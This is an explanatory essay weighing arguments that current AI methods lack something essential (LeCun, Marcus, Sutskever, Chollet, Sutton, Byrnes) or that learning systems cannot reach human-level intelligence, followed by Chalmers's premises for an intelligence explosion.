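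METR's review of Anthropic, the most recent look inside an AI company, found no sign that algorithms, computation or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and said that it had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check it, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

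The case for current methods assumes that loss and time horizons keep improving at roughly their recent rates, and that skill on checkable tasks carries over to judgment. It also assumes a continued supply of power, chips, data and investment, which a war over Taiwan (where most advanced chips come from) or a fall in the stock market could interrupt. Finally, it assumes that nobody deliberately stops the work. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on a level of loss they will not go below until they can better understand and monitor their systems. If they did, human-level AI might not arrive on schedule even though current methods could have produced it.

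## The case that current methods lack something essential

Many critics of current methods accept that models have improved and will keep improving, but they think human-level AI needs something further that more computation will not supply. Models' test scores can rise for years without the models acquiring an ability that the tests don't measure.

Several of these critics helped build the methods they now consider inadequate. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist while it built the early GPT models. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They name different missing ingredients, so answering one critic's objection may not answer the others'.

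### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known objection is a piece of arithmetic. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

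If each token has an independent 1 percent chance of making an answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct about 37 percent of the time. At 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, the chance is about one in 23,000. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), Yann LeCun wrote that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still presenting the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

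Nobody disputes the algebra, but it depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and a wrong step can never be repaired. Without the third assumption, the chance of being on track need not fall toward zero as the answer gets longer. Suppose an answer that has gone wrong has a 10 percent chance of getting back on track at each step. With the same 1 percent error rate, the chance of being on track settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 percent, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 100,000.

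Mistakes are easiest to repair when something outside the model can detect them. If Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, rejects a step, the system can try another. Miranda proposes measuring whether systems with such a checker behave more like the repair model or more like LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) challenges the other two assumptions. Drawing on earlier studies, it argues that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens, such as those that state a fact or reverse the direction of an argument, depend on distant context. The rest follow from grammar and the text already on the page. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer depend on distant context, each with a 1 percent error rate, and the others are almost always right, the whole answer is correct about 40 percent of the time.

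That is thousands of times better than LeCun's figure, but the decay is still exponential if difficult tokens make up the same share of longer texts. It becomes slower than exponential only if that share falls as the text grows. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but have not measured it.

LeCun's formula also gives a reason to keep scaling. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that a gain of less than one percentage point looks trivial on short tests but can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

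The experiments in that paper partly support LeCun, though. The researchers gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. The models became more likely to make mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes. Making a model larger did not fix this, but letting it reason before answering reduced the effect. Errors are therefore not independent, contrary to the formula's assumption, and without reasoning, one error can make later errors more likely.

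*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a more formal version of the worry, which assumes that later tokens never correct an earlier error. This assumption is reasonable for a text that a model writes once from beginning to end, but it poorly describes an agent that runs tests, finds failures and rewrites its code.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that compounding errors show at most that a model can fail to carry out a plan. The paper also raises the possibility that training on next tokens never teaches a model to plan. The researchers trained models to find a route through a simple map, where several long paths lead out from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. During training, the model always sees the correct route so far, so after the first step it only has to follow the path. The first step requires looking ahead,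 but the model gets almost no useful training on it. In tests, models chose the first step no better than chance.

This is a better argument than (1 − e)^n for the view that text prediction lacks something. It applies less to reinforcement learning, which scores a model on routes it produced itself.

### World models

LeCun's other main objection, which would hold even if models made no errors, is that they do not understand the physical world because they have no world model. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) gives his definition of a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model could plan by simulating actions before taking them. LeCun told his audience that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions.

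LeCun doubts that anyone can learn such a model from text alone. In his 2024 slides, a large language model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumes that two million optic nerve fibers each carry about 10 bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much data as the model. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he was still comparing chatbots with small children in Paris in July 2026.

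Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because most of what reaches the eye is redundant. A kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next. Children who are born blind also learn how the world works, so having so much visual data can't be essential. But these children learn by moving around and handling things, which a model trained on text cannot do.

Developers already train models on video, but LeCun argues that the usual approach, in which a network fills in the missing part of its data, works badly for images. A sentence has a limited number of plausible next words, while a video of a street has endless plausible next frames, which differ in details as small as the movement of each leaf. A network that has to predict every pixel uses up its capacity on details that nobody could predict.

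His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the next scene rather than its pixels. One network summarizes the present scene as a list of numbers, and another does the same for the next scene. A predictor takes the first summary, together with any action, and predicts the second. The training penalty depends only on how the predicted summary differs from the actual one, so the networks can ignore the leaves and still track the car.

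However, the networks could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every scene the same summary, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this failure, which researchers call collapse, LeCun adds a training term that favors summaries containing as much information as possible.

A complete system would search for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to its goal without breaking fixed safety limits. It would plan at several levels of detail. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the aim is to reduce the distance to Paris, so getting to the airport becomes a subgoal. To reach the airport he needs a taxi, and to find one he has to go down to the street.

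LeCun left Meta to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars. Its approach would still use neural networks that learn by prediction. But he rejects large language models and, more broadly, any system that learns by generating its data in full detail. He also wants to use reinforcement learning only when planning fails.

Yann LeCun's list of things that language models can't do has become shorter. In 2024 it included reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools. By October 2026 he granted that they perform very well in programming and mathematics, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk in Seoul. He explained that those fields involve predictable sequences, whereas most information in the real world is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, he said, yet nobody has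 built a car that drives itself under all conditions.

This concession bears on whether AI progress could run away, because AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics. A system that can't clear a dinner table might still help to design its successor. Even if LeCun is right that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, their weakness in the physical world might not prevent faster AI research.

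He does expect machines to surpass people eventually. In April 2026 he told the audience at Brown that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. In September he said in Paris that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge, but not in the next three years (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026).

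### Generalizing to unfamiliar cases

Marcus has been making one argument about neural networks since the 1990s, when he trained a small network to copy binary numbers. All the training examples were even, so the last digit was always 0. The network learned to copy even numbers it had never seen, but when he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it output 1110.

A person would assume the rule was "copy the input". The network had in effect learned a separate rule for each digit, and for the last digit the examples fitted "always write 0" as well as they fitted copying. Marcus concluded that networks generalize well among cases that resemble their training data and unreliably beyond them. On this view, scaling widens the range of familiar cases, but networks would still be unreliable outside it.

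He proposes adding symbols, meaning the explicit variables and rules of ordinary computer programs. The instruction "output x" works for any x, including numbers unlike any the programmer had in mind. Researchers call systems that combine networks with symbols "neurosymbolic."

The obvious answer to the copying experiment today is that a model that can write and run a program doesn't need to copy the number itself. Marcus sees this as proof that he was right. In a November 2026 interview quoted in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023, and that all do this but none wants to admit it. He blames pride and money, since a simple story about bigger models is easier to sell to investors.

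Infobae's reporting gives his view some support. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which had more than 500,000 lines and did not include the model. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 percent of the code was infrastructure around the simple loop between model and program.

Marcus was also pleased by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. It builds explicit symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar puzzle environments and uses them to work out its moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. He added that outsiders do not know how robust the ability is, which he considered the key question. He also expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

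If Marcus is right about how companies build their products, his objection has lost much of its force against current methods, because they now include the symbolic parts he asked for. The objection still applies to relying only on a larger network. It is also hard to tell how much credit belongs to the symbolic parts and how much to the network. In the expert systems of the 1980s, programmers wrote a specialist's knowledge into rules by hand, whereas the rules in a modern harness mostly manage permissions, tools and memory, and the knowledge of the subject comes from the network. Astra appears to have written its symbolic notes by itself, so a believer in scaling could reasonably claim that result too.

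Sutskever also thinks the weakness is in generalization, but he does not propose symbols as the solution. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He used this to explain why systems can score very well on difficult tests and then make elementary mistakes in ordinary work, such as bringing back one bug while fixing another.

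He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Current models are like the first student but with even more practice, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and on additional generated ones.

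Sutskever said after the interview that scaling present methods would keep producing improvements, but that something important would continue to be missing. He described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research. He has ideas about the missing principle but declined to explain them, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, is pursuing them. He estimated that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

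Developers may not need to solve the problem he describes. They can give a model 10,000 hours of practice in each skill and then run millions of copies, so it hardly matters if a person could have learned the skill in 100 hours. This could work for established professions, where next year's tasks resemble last year's. It may not work as well for research, because the most valuable research problems are ones nobody has solved before, and there may be nothing similar to practice on.

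François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, based a definition of intelligence on the same distinction. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is a poor measure because a developer can buy it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. What he wanted to measure was how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without the technical details, his formula has roughly this form:

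intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The result is averaged over many tasks. If two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after a million, they have equal skill, but the first is far more intelligent. On this definition, a system could outperform professionals in a hundred fields without being very intelligent, if it needed an enormous amount of training for each one.

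Chollet proposes systems that learn programs from examples. Given a few puzzles with their solutions, such a system would search for a short program that turns each puzzle into its solution, using a neural network to guide the search. A short program that fits three examples will often work on a fourth, much as the program "output x" that fits even numbers also works on odd ones.

Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) repeats Chollet's harshest remark about language models, that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet said this in 2024, before reasoning models existed. When OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, he called it a real advance in adapting to new tasks, and in 2025 he said that he had shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. He objects mainly to networks that retrieve what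 they have memorized, and he has credited later systems with doing more.

### Learning after training ends

Bostrom compares current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day on the job, a handicap that better test scores would not remove. Patel illustrated the problem in 2025 with a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play well on the first attempt, but nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

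Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney Business School, argue that a language model does not become more capable through use because its weights, or parameters, are frozen.

Sutton's criticism is more radical. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, but an intelligent system has to predict what will happen. He argued that a model trained by imitation makes no such predictions, so later events can't correct it. Sutton wants agents that act, observe the consequences and keep learning for as long as they run, with no separate training phase.

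His position surprises people who know him for "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay that believers in scaling often quote. In it, he argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. Many readers took language models to be the perfect example. Sutton thinks they may turn out to be another method that depends on human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

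Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks meets part of this demand, since the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But the developer supplies the tasks, and the model stops learning before anyone uses the product.

Simply leaving the training switched on would not work well. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks, one after another, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks gradually lost the ability to learn. They got 89 percent of answers right on an early task but only 77 percent on the 2,000th, which is about what a much simpler linear model achieves. This is a serious defect in the standard procedure, but the researchers largely prevented it with a modest change, resetting a small number of little-used units as training went on.

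Networks also forget what they have learned, and *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) bases an argument about the singularity on this. When a network trains on a new task, the algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce errors on that task alone, so new learning overwrites old learning. Developers can mix in examples of earlier tasks, but an agent that met millions of situations would have to store and rehearse a rapidly growing set of examples.

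According to Erden, a self-improving system must learn from new experience without losing old knowledge, decide for itself what it needs to find out, and combine existing skills into more complex ones. Erden argues that current systems can do none of this and that there is "no mechanistic path" from them to the recursive improvement a singularity requires. Large amounts of data can't make up for this, because nobody has data about discoveries not yet made.

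Erden proposes a different AI design based on evolutionary biology. Organisms reuse complex parts by changing when and where genes switch them on. In one experiment with fruit flies, activating a single gene in the wrong place produced an eye-like structure on a wing. An AI system built on this principle would seal off the skills it had learned, control them from a higher level and grow new parts where it needed them. Erden expects such a system to improve its model of the world, use it to act more effectively, gather better information as a result and improve the model again. He argues that this cycle could produce a singularity, but that current methods cannot.

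It overstates how much current models forget. Developers train a model in several stages, and although the model forgets some things along the way, at the end it still knows the grammar and geography it learned in the first stage.

The argument also leaves out a way for each generation of AI systems to be better than the last without any individual model learning continually, as a person does. A system can write code, run experiments and produce training problems for a successor, which the company then trains from scratch on old and new material together. Anthropic and OpenAI already use their models for parts of this work.

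Frozen weights would still slow such a process down. A human researcher learns from every failed experiment and uses the lesson the next morning, while a model has to rely on its notes until it is next trained. If training takes months, that is a serious disadvantage in work that depends on accumulated judgment. How serious depends on how much a system can learn from notes, and Patel's saxophone teacher may be a misleading analogy. Playing an instrument is a physical skill that nobody can learn by reading, whereas a good record of failed experiments is useful to any competent scientist.

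### A runaway without language models

Most of these critics expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. Byrnes also has doubts about language models, but his forecast is more alarming.

Byrnes argues that language models owe most of their ability to imitation. They learn from text in which people have already worked things out, and they are much weaker at building up new understanding over a long period. Humans together invented language, science and an industrial economy without any such text to learn from. Byrnes concludes that the brain must use a more powerful learning method than those in today's models. He thinks it is a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent builds a model of the world, plans with it and keeps updating it, and he expects researchers to discover how it works.

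Byrnes thinks the brain's method is fairly simple, so a program that used it might look unimpressive until the last few pieces were in place. He guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would then take between zero and 30 person-years of research, which a small team could do in months. The program might also need far less computation than a language model, so restrictions on large data centers would not necessarily prevent superintelligence.

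Many researchers doubt that the brain's method is so simple, or that anyone could discover it without years of visible and gradually improving attempts. The history of deep learning supports their doubts, since its main ideas were decades old before they worked well, and turning them into useful products took a great deal of engineering. But if Byrnes is right, a plateau in language models would be no evidence against a singularity.

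### How common these doubts are

In a survey often quoted in this debate, 76 percent of those who answered the question considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the result in a March 2025 report. Its panel on the future of AI research received 475 responses to the survey, about two-thirds of them from academics.

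The number is accurate, but people often draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports. The respondents chose to take part, so they were not a random sample of the field. Academics outnumbered the industry researchers who have direct experience with the largest models. "Scaling up" also suggests using the same methods with more computing power, so a respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect a few improvements to those methods to be enough. Most of the progress in reasoning models came after the survey.

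The question also wasn't about when AGI would arrive. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047, assuming that science continued without disruption. The two results are compatible if researchers expect new ideas before then.

Most critics of current methods believe that machines will match or surpass human intelligence, and several are building systems they hope will do so.

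| Skeptic | What the skeptic denies | Proposed instead | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | That language models can reach human-level intelligence; he keeps deep learning | World models that predict in an abstract space | Not by early 2031 for human-level AI |
| Marcus | That neural networks are enough on their own, at any scale | Networks combined with symbolic components | Most likely not this decade for superintelligence |
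| Sutton | That imitating human text leads to intelligence, or that learning can stop before use | Agents that learn continually from experience | – |
| Sutskever | That scaling alone will make models generalize as people do; he keeps deep learning | A new learning principle, which he has not disclosed | 5 to 20 years from November 2025 for a system that learns as well as a person |
| Chollet | That skill from large amounts of training amounts to intelligence | Searching for programs, with a neural network as guide | About 2030 for AGI |
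| Riemer and Peter | That a model with frozen weights can improve through use | – | – |
| Erden | That today's deep learning, including its basic training method, can lead to self-improvement | Modular systems that grow and preserve what they have learned | – |
| Byrnes | That language models can reach superintelligence, even with further training | Reinforcement learning closer to the brain's | Years or decades away, then a very fast runaway |

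## Arguments that no learning system of this kind could succeed

LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes think language models will fail, but they expect some other learning machine to succeed. A few skeptics believe that no learning machine can. They argue more from mathematics than from test results, so if they are right, future benchmark scores won't change the conclusion.

### Learning to act like a person

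The most technical of these arguments comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She and her co-authors grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they allow that human-like AI is possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that machine learning can't produce it in practice. Their argument has three premises:

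1. To build human-like AI by machine learning, a developer has to use examples of human behavior to find a program that behaves roughly as people do.
2. No efficient method can find such a program.
3. Every AI that developers finish comes from an efficient method, or from a slower one that they cut short.

They conclude that no AI that anyone builds in the next few decades will be even roughly human-like.

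To prove premise 2, the researchers imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Each of her examples pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. A situation s is a string of n binary digits, so n measures how much detail it contains. B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the smaller set that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, short enough to fit in her computer's memory, for which

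Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability of doing so by picking a behavior at random. If people might do 10 of 1,000 possible things, random picking succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin can be tiny, provided it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n³. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. The researchers deliberately made the requirement this weak, because if Ingenia can't meet it, real engineers with worse data should have no chance.

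The proof links Ingenia's task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of n binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. That sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

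1. Suppose that an efficient learning method can do Ingenia's task.
2. Give it the examples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, Ingenia's task requires the method to sometimes find one that beats chance. If no program beats chance, whatever the method produces will fail the test. Either way, the answer is almost certainly correct. The method can't exist, because it would efficiently solve a puzzle that has no efficient solution.

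"Intractable" here means NP-hard. An efficient method for the task, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, would also yield efficient methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems for which computer scientists have found none in decades of trying. Nearly everyone in the field believes that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, but nobody has proved it. Without an efficient method, the number of steps can grow very rapidly. If it doubled with every extra binary digit, 50 digits would take about 10^15 steps, which a supercomputer performs in a fraction of a second, while 300 digits would take about 10^90.

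The result rules out an efficient method that works on every possible set of examples, but it still allows for success in simple situations, or for a method that works well on the examples people care about and fails on others. For example, computer programs routinely solve large scheduling problems, even though scheduling in general is NP-hard.

### What the proof assumes about people

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof is about the wrong examples. The examples in the description of Ingenia's task come from human behavior, but the proof allows them to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Step 2 above therefore gives the learning method puzzle strings that may have nothing to do with people. A method could fail on those strings and still learn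 human behavior very well, without contradiction.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to other tasks. If one replaces human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the proof works just as well and implies that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

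Human behavior is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess. Learning methods also have built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, and the right ones can make an otherwise infeasible search manageable. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet are built on the assumption that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language studies, summarized a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and inductive biases are assumptions of this kind.

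The argument in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) has a similar problem. Finding mathematical proofs is provably hard in general, but the paper concedes that this would matter less if the cases people care about were much easier than the worst ones. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, so they can handle at least some of those cases.

One possible reply to Guerzhoy is that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm, including ciphers whose rules nobody could work out from examples of their output. Some human behavior may then be as unlearnable as the proof requires. Guerzhoy considers this reply and doubts that it works. If the examples include the intermediate steps people write down, those steps may be much easier to learn. If the examples leave out a secret key, predicting the output is impossible, but the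 task is also unnatural. Other people couldn't do it either, so a machine that failed would be no less capable than a human.

Van Rooij and colleagues also reply with evidence, saying that AI looks human-like only in undemanding tests and that existing systems don't meet even Ingenia's low standard. This is hard to reconcile with results in text prediction. Chinchilla typically assigns about 14 percent probability to the token that a person wrote next, while a random choice from its vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would be right a few thousandths of a percent of the time. Existing systems easily meet Ingenia's standard on text, though text is only a part of human behavior and one model can't refute a theorem about what happens as n grows.

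These arguments work better against the claim that AGI is inevitable. Guaranteeing success would require a search method that provably works, and nobody has one. But Altman and Aschenbrenner mostly extrapolate from trends. Their forecasts depend on those trends continuing and can be right without any guarantee.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable. The right inductive biases might not exist, or researchers might never find them. His objection leaves the question open, as it was before the theorem.

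### Minds as complex systems

The philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, reject the possibility of AGI more completely. According to the publisher's description, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons". They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that would let them run on a computer.

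The conclusion doesn't follow from those two claims alone. A condensed version in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, which covers the first edition, includes the missing step:

1. To build AGI, developers must emulate in software the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence.
2. That system is complex and dynamic.
3. Nobody can model such systems well enough for a computer to emulate them.
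4. Therefore, AGI on a computer is impossible.

A complex dynamic system, such as the weather, has many parts that keep affecting one another, so small differences can grow into large ones. Simon (2023), a review of the book, identifies the claim about modeling such systems as the one the book's argument depends on. Landgrebe and Smith also use this claim to argue that machines will never master human language and that nobody will ever copy a mind into a computer.

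William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, accepts a weaker version of premise 3 than the argument needs. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023), he objects that the book establishes only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. Smith's own remarks suggest the same. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe were "not holding our breath". They may be right not to expect such a revolution, but "never" is too strong if new mathematics could remove a barrier.

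Premise 3 also depends on how good a model has to be. Weather models give useful forecasts several days ahead, even though no computer can calculate exactly what the atmosphere will do next month. Similarly, an emulation of a brain would only need to think roughly as well as a person does, and the difficulty of predicting exactly what a particular person will think doesn't show that this is impossible.

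Premise 1 is weaker still, because a machine can match an ability without modeling the brain that has it. Chess programs beat world champions but contain no model of a champion's brain. A student can become as good a mathematician as her teacher without having a working model of his brain. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct answers regardless of how a person might have reached them.

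A defender of the book could answer that chess has fixed rules, while conversation, politics and science change as people take part in them, so past records are a poor guide to the future. This is a serious worry, close to Marcus's point about unfamiliar cases. But it is a claim about how well learning systems generalize, which researchers can test, and no longer depends on whether anyone can write down equations for the brain.

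### Errors that no model can avoid

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the narrower claim that language models can never stop making false statements. "Hallucination" usually means a plausible but false statement, but they use it for any mismatch between a model's answer and the correct answer given by some computable function. They show that no language model can learn every such function, so a model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong.

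Results of this type often use a diagonal argument. Suppose someone numbers every model on a list and every possible question. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list, however good, is then wrong at least once.

The proof is valid, but it works by defining the correct answers so that the models fail. It guarantees only that a model will make at least one mistake among infinitely many questions, and it doesn't identify any question of practical interest that a model must get wrong. The title of another paper summarizes the situation: *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

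Outside help doesn't fully solve the problem. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from Xu's result that models need document search and human intervention because they can't remove all their own errors. These measures may help a great deal in practice, but a model combined with a search program is still a computer program, so someone could construct a diagonal argument against it too.

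Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer. A program with a calculator and a database of established facts could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to all the others. This doesn't contradict Xu's theorem, because Xu's definition of hallucination includes replying "I don't know" when a correct answer exists, while Kalai and colleagues count only false answers.

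"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of models' guessing to the way researchers score them. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model loses nothing by guessing. If the test instead deducts nine points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), derived a minimum rate of false statements for models that predict text well. It warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. It also noted that almost any language model gives some probability to every possible string of text, including false ones, so showing that the rate is above zero is trivial, and its size matters much more.

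People make errors too. Scientists publish false results and programmers write bugs, but both fields still advance because other people find many of the mistakes. A related theorem shows that any consistent formal system of sufficient power leaves some statements undecidable. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies it to language models, but concedes that human reasoning has the same limit if it is also a finite system of this kind.

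An intelligence explosion would likewise depend on how many errors go uncaught. Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes to its successor, 40 of them harmful. If tests catch 95 percent of the harmful changes and pass all the good ones, the developers adopt 60 improvements and 2 mistakes. The compounding errors LeCun describes would be a threat only if nothing caught them along the way. Some mistakes are hard to catch, such as choosing a research direction that leads nowhere. Declining to answer avoids mistakes, but a researcher who says "I don't know" to every open question discovers nothing. These are practical limits on speed and reliability, and Xu's theorem does not estimate them.

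### What would follow if the arguments were sound

If the intractability theorem applied to human behavior, it would rule out learning even a rough copy of the human mind from examples of what people do. Psychologists could not then use AI systems as stand-ins for human subjects, which is one of van Rooij's main concerns. A singularity might still be possible, because Ingenia's program passes only by doing things that a person might do. A chess program fails on moves that are too good for any person to find, and an AI that discovered better learning algorithms could fail in the same way. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to reasoning and problem-solving, but there too they mean modeling how people do it. Success on ImageNet counts against the assumption that a problem that is hard over all possible examples is also hard over the ones that matter.

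Xu's theorem holds for any computer program, without such a condition, so a superintelligence running on a computer would be wrong about some things. OpenAI uses its research agents even though they are often wrong.

If sound, Landgrebe and Smith's argument would have by far the largest consequences. It would rule out LeCun's world models and Byrnes's brain-like learner along with language models, because all of them run on computers. Of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, it would leave open biological improvement of the brain and perhaps the two that combine people with machines. But the argument depends on premise 1, which is the premise that existing systems count against most directly. The first edition of their book appeared in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have held conversations on almost any subject with programs whose developers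 never tried to emulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith can deny that this amounts to mastering language, but then they need a test of mastery that doesn't already assume a brain.

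## The case that advanced AI would not set off a runaway

Other skeptics are willing to grant that machines will one day match people at intellectual work, perhaps through current methods, but they doubt that an explosion would follow. Good's famous passage was only a few sentences long, so they had little in it to dispute. Chalmers and Bostrom later spelled out what an explosion would require, and many of the skeptics' objections are replies to one or the other.

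### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than any person, and AI++ is superintelligence. He argues that AI++ will come, from three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

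Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows a far slower rise than Altman or Kokotajlo expects. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years.

He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to simulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to produce it faster.

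The second premise depends on how developers build the first AI. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve that method to produce geniuses. If machine learning produces an AI, however, developers can probably improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

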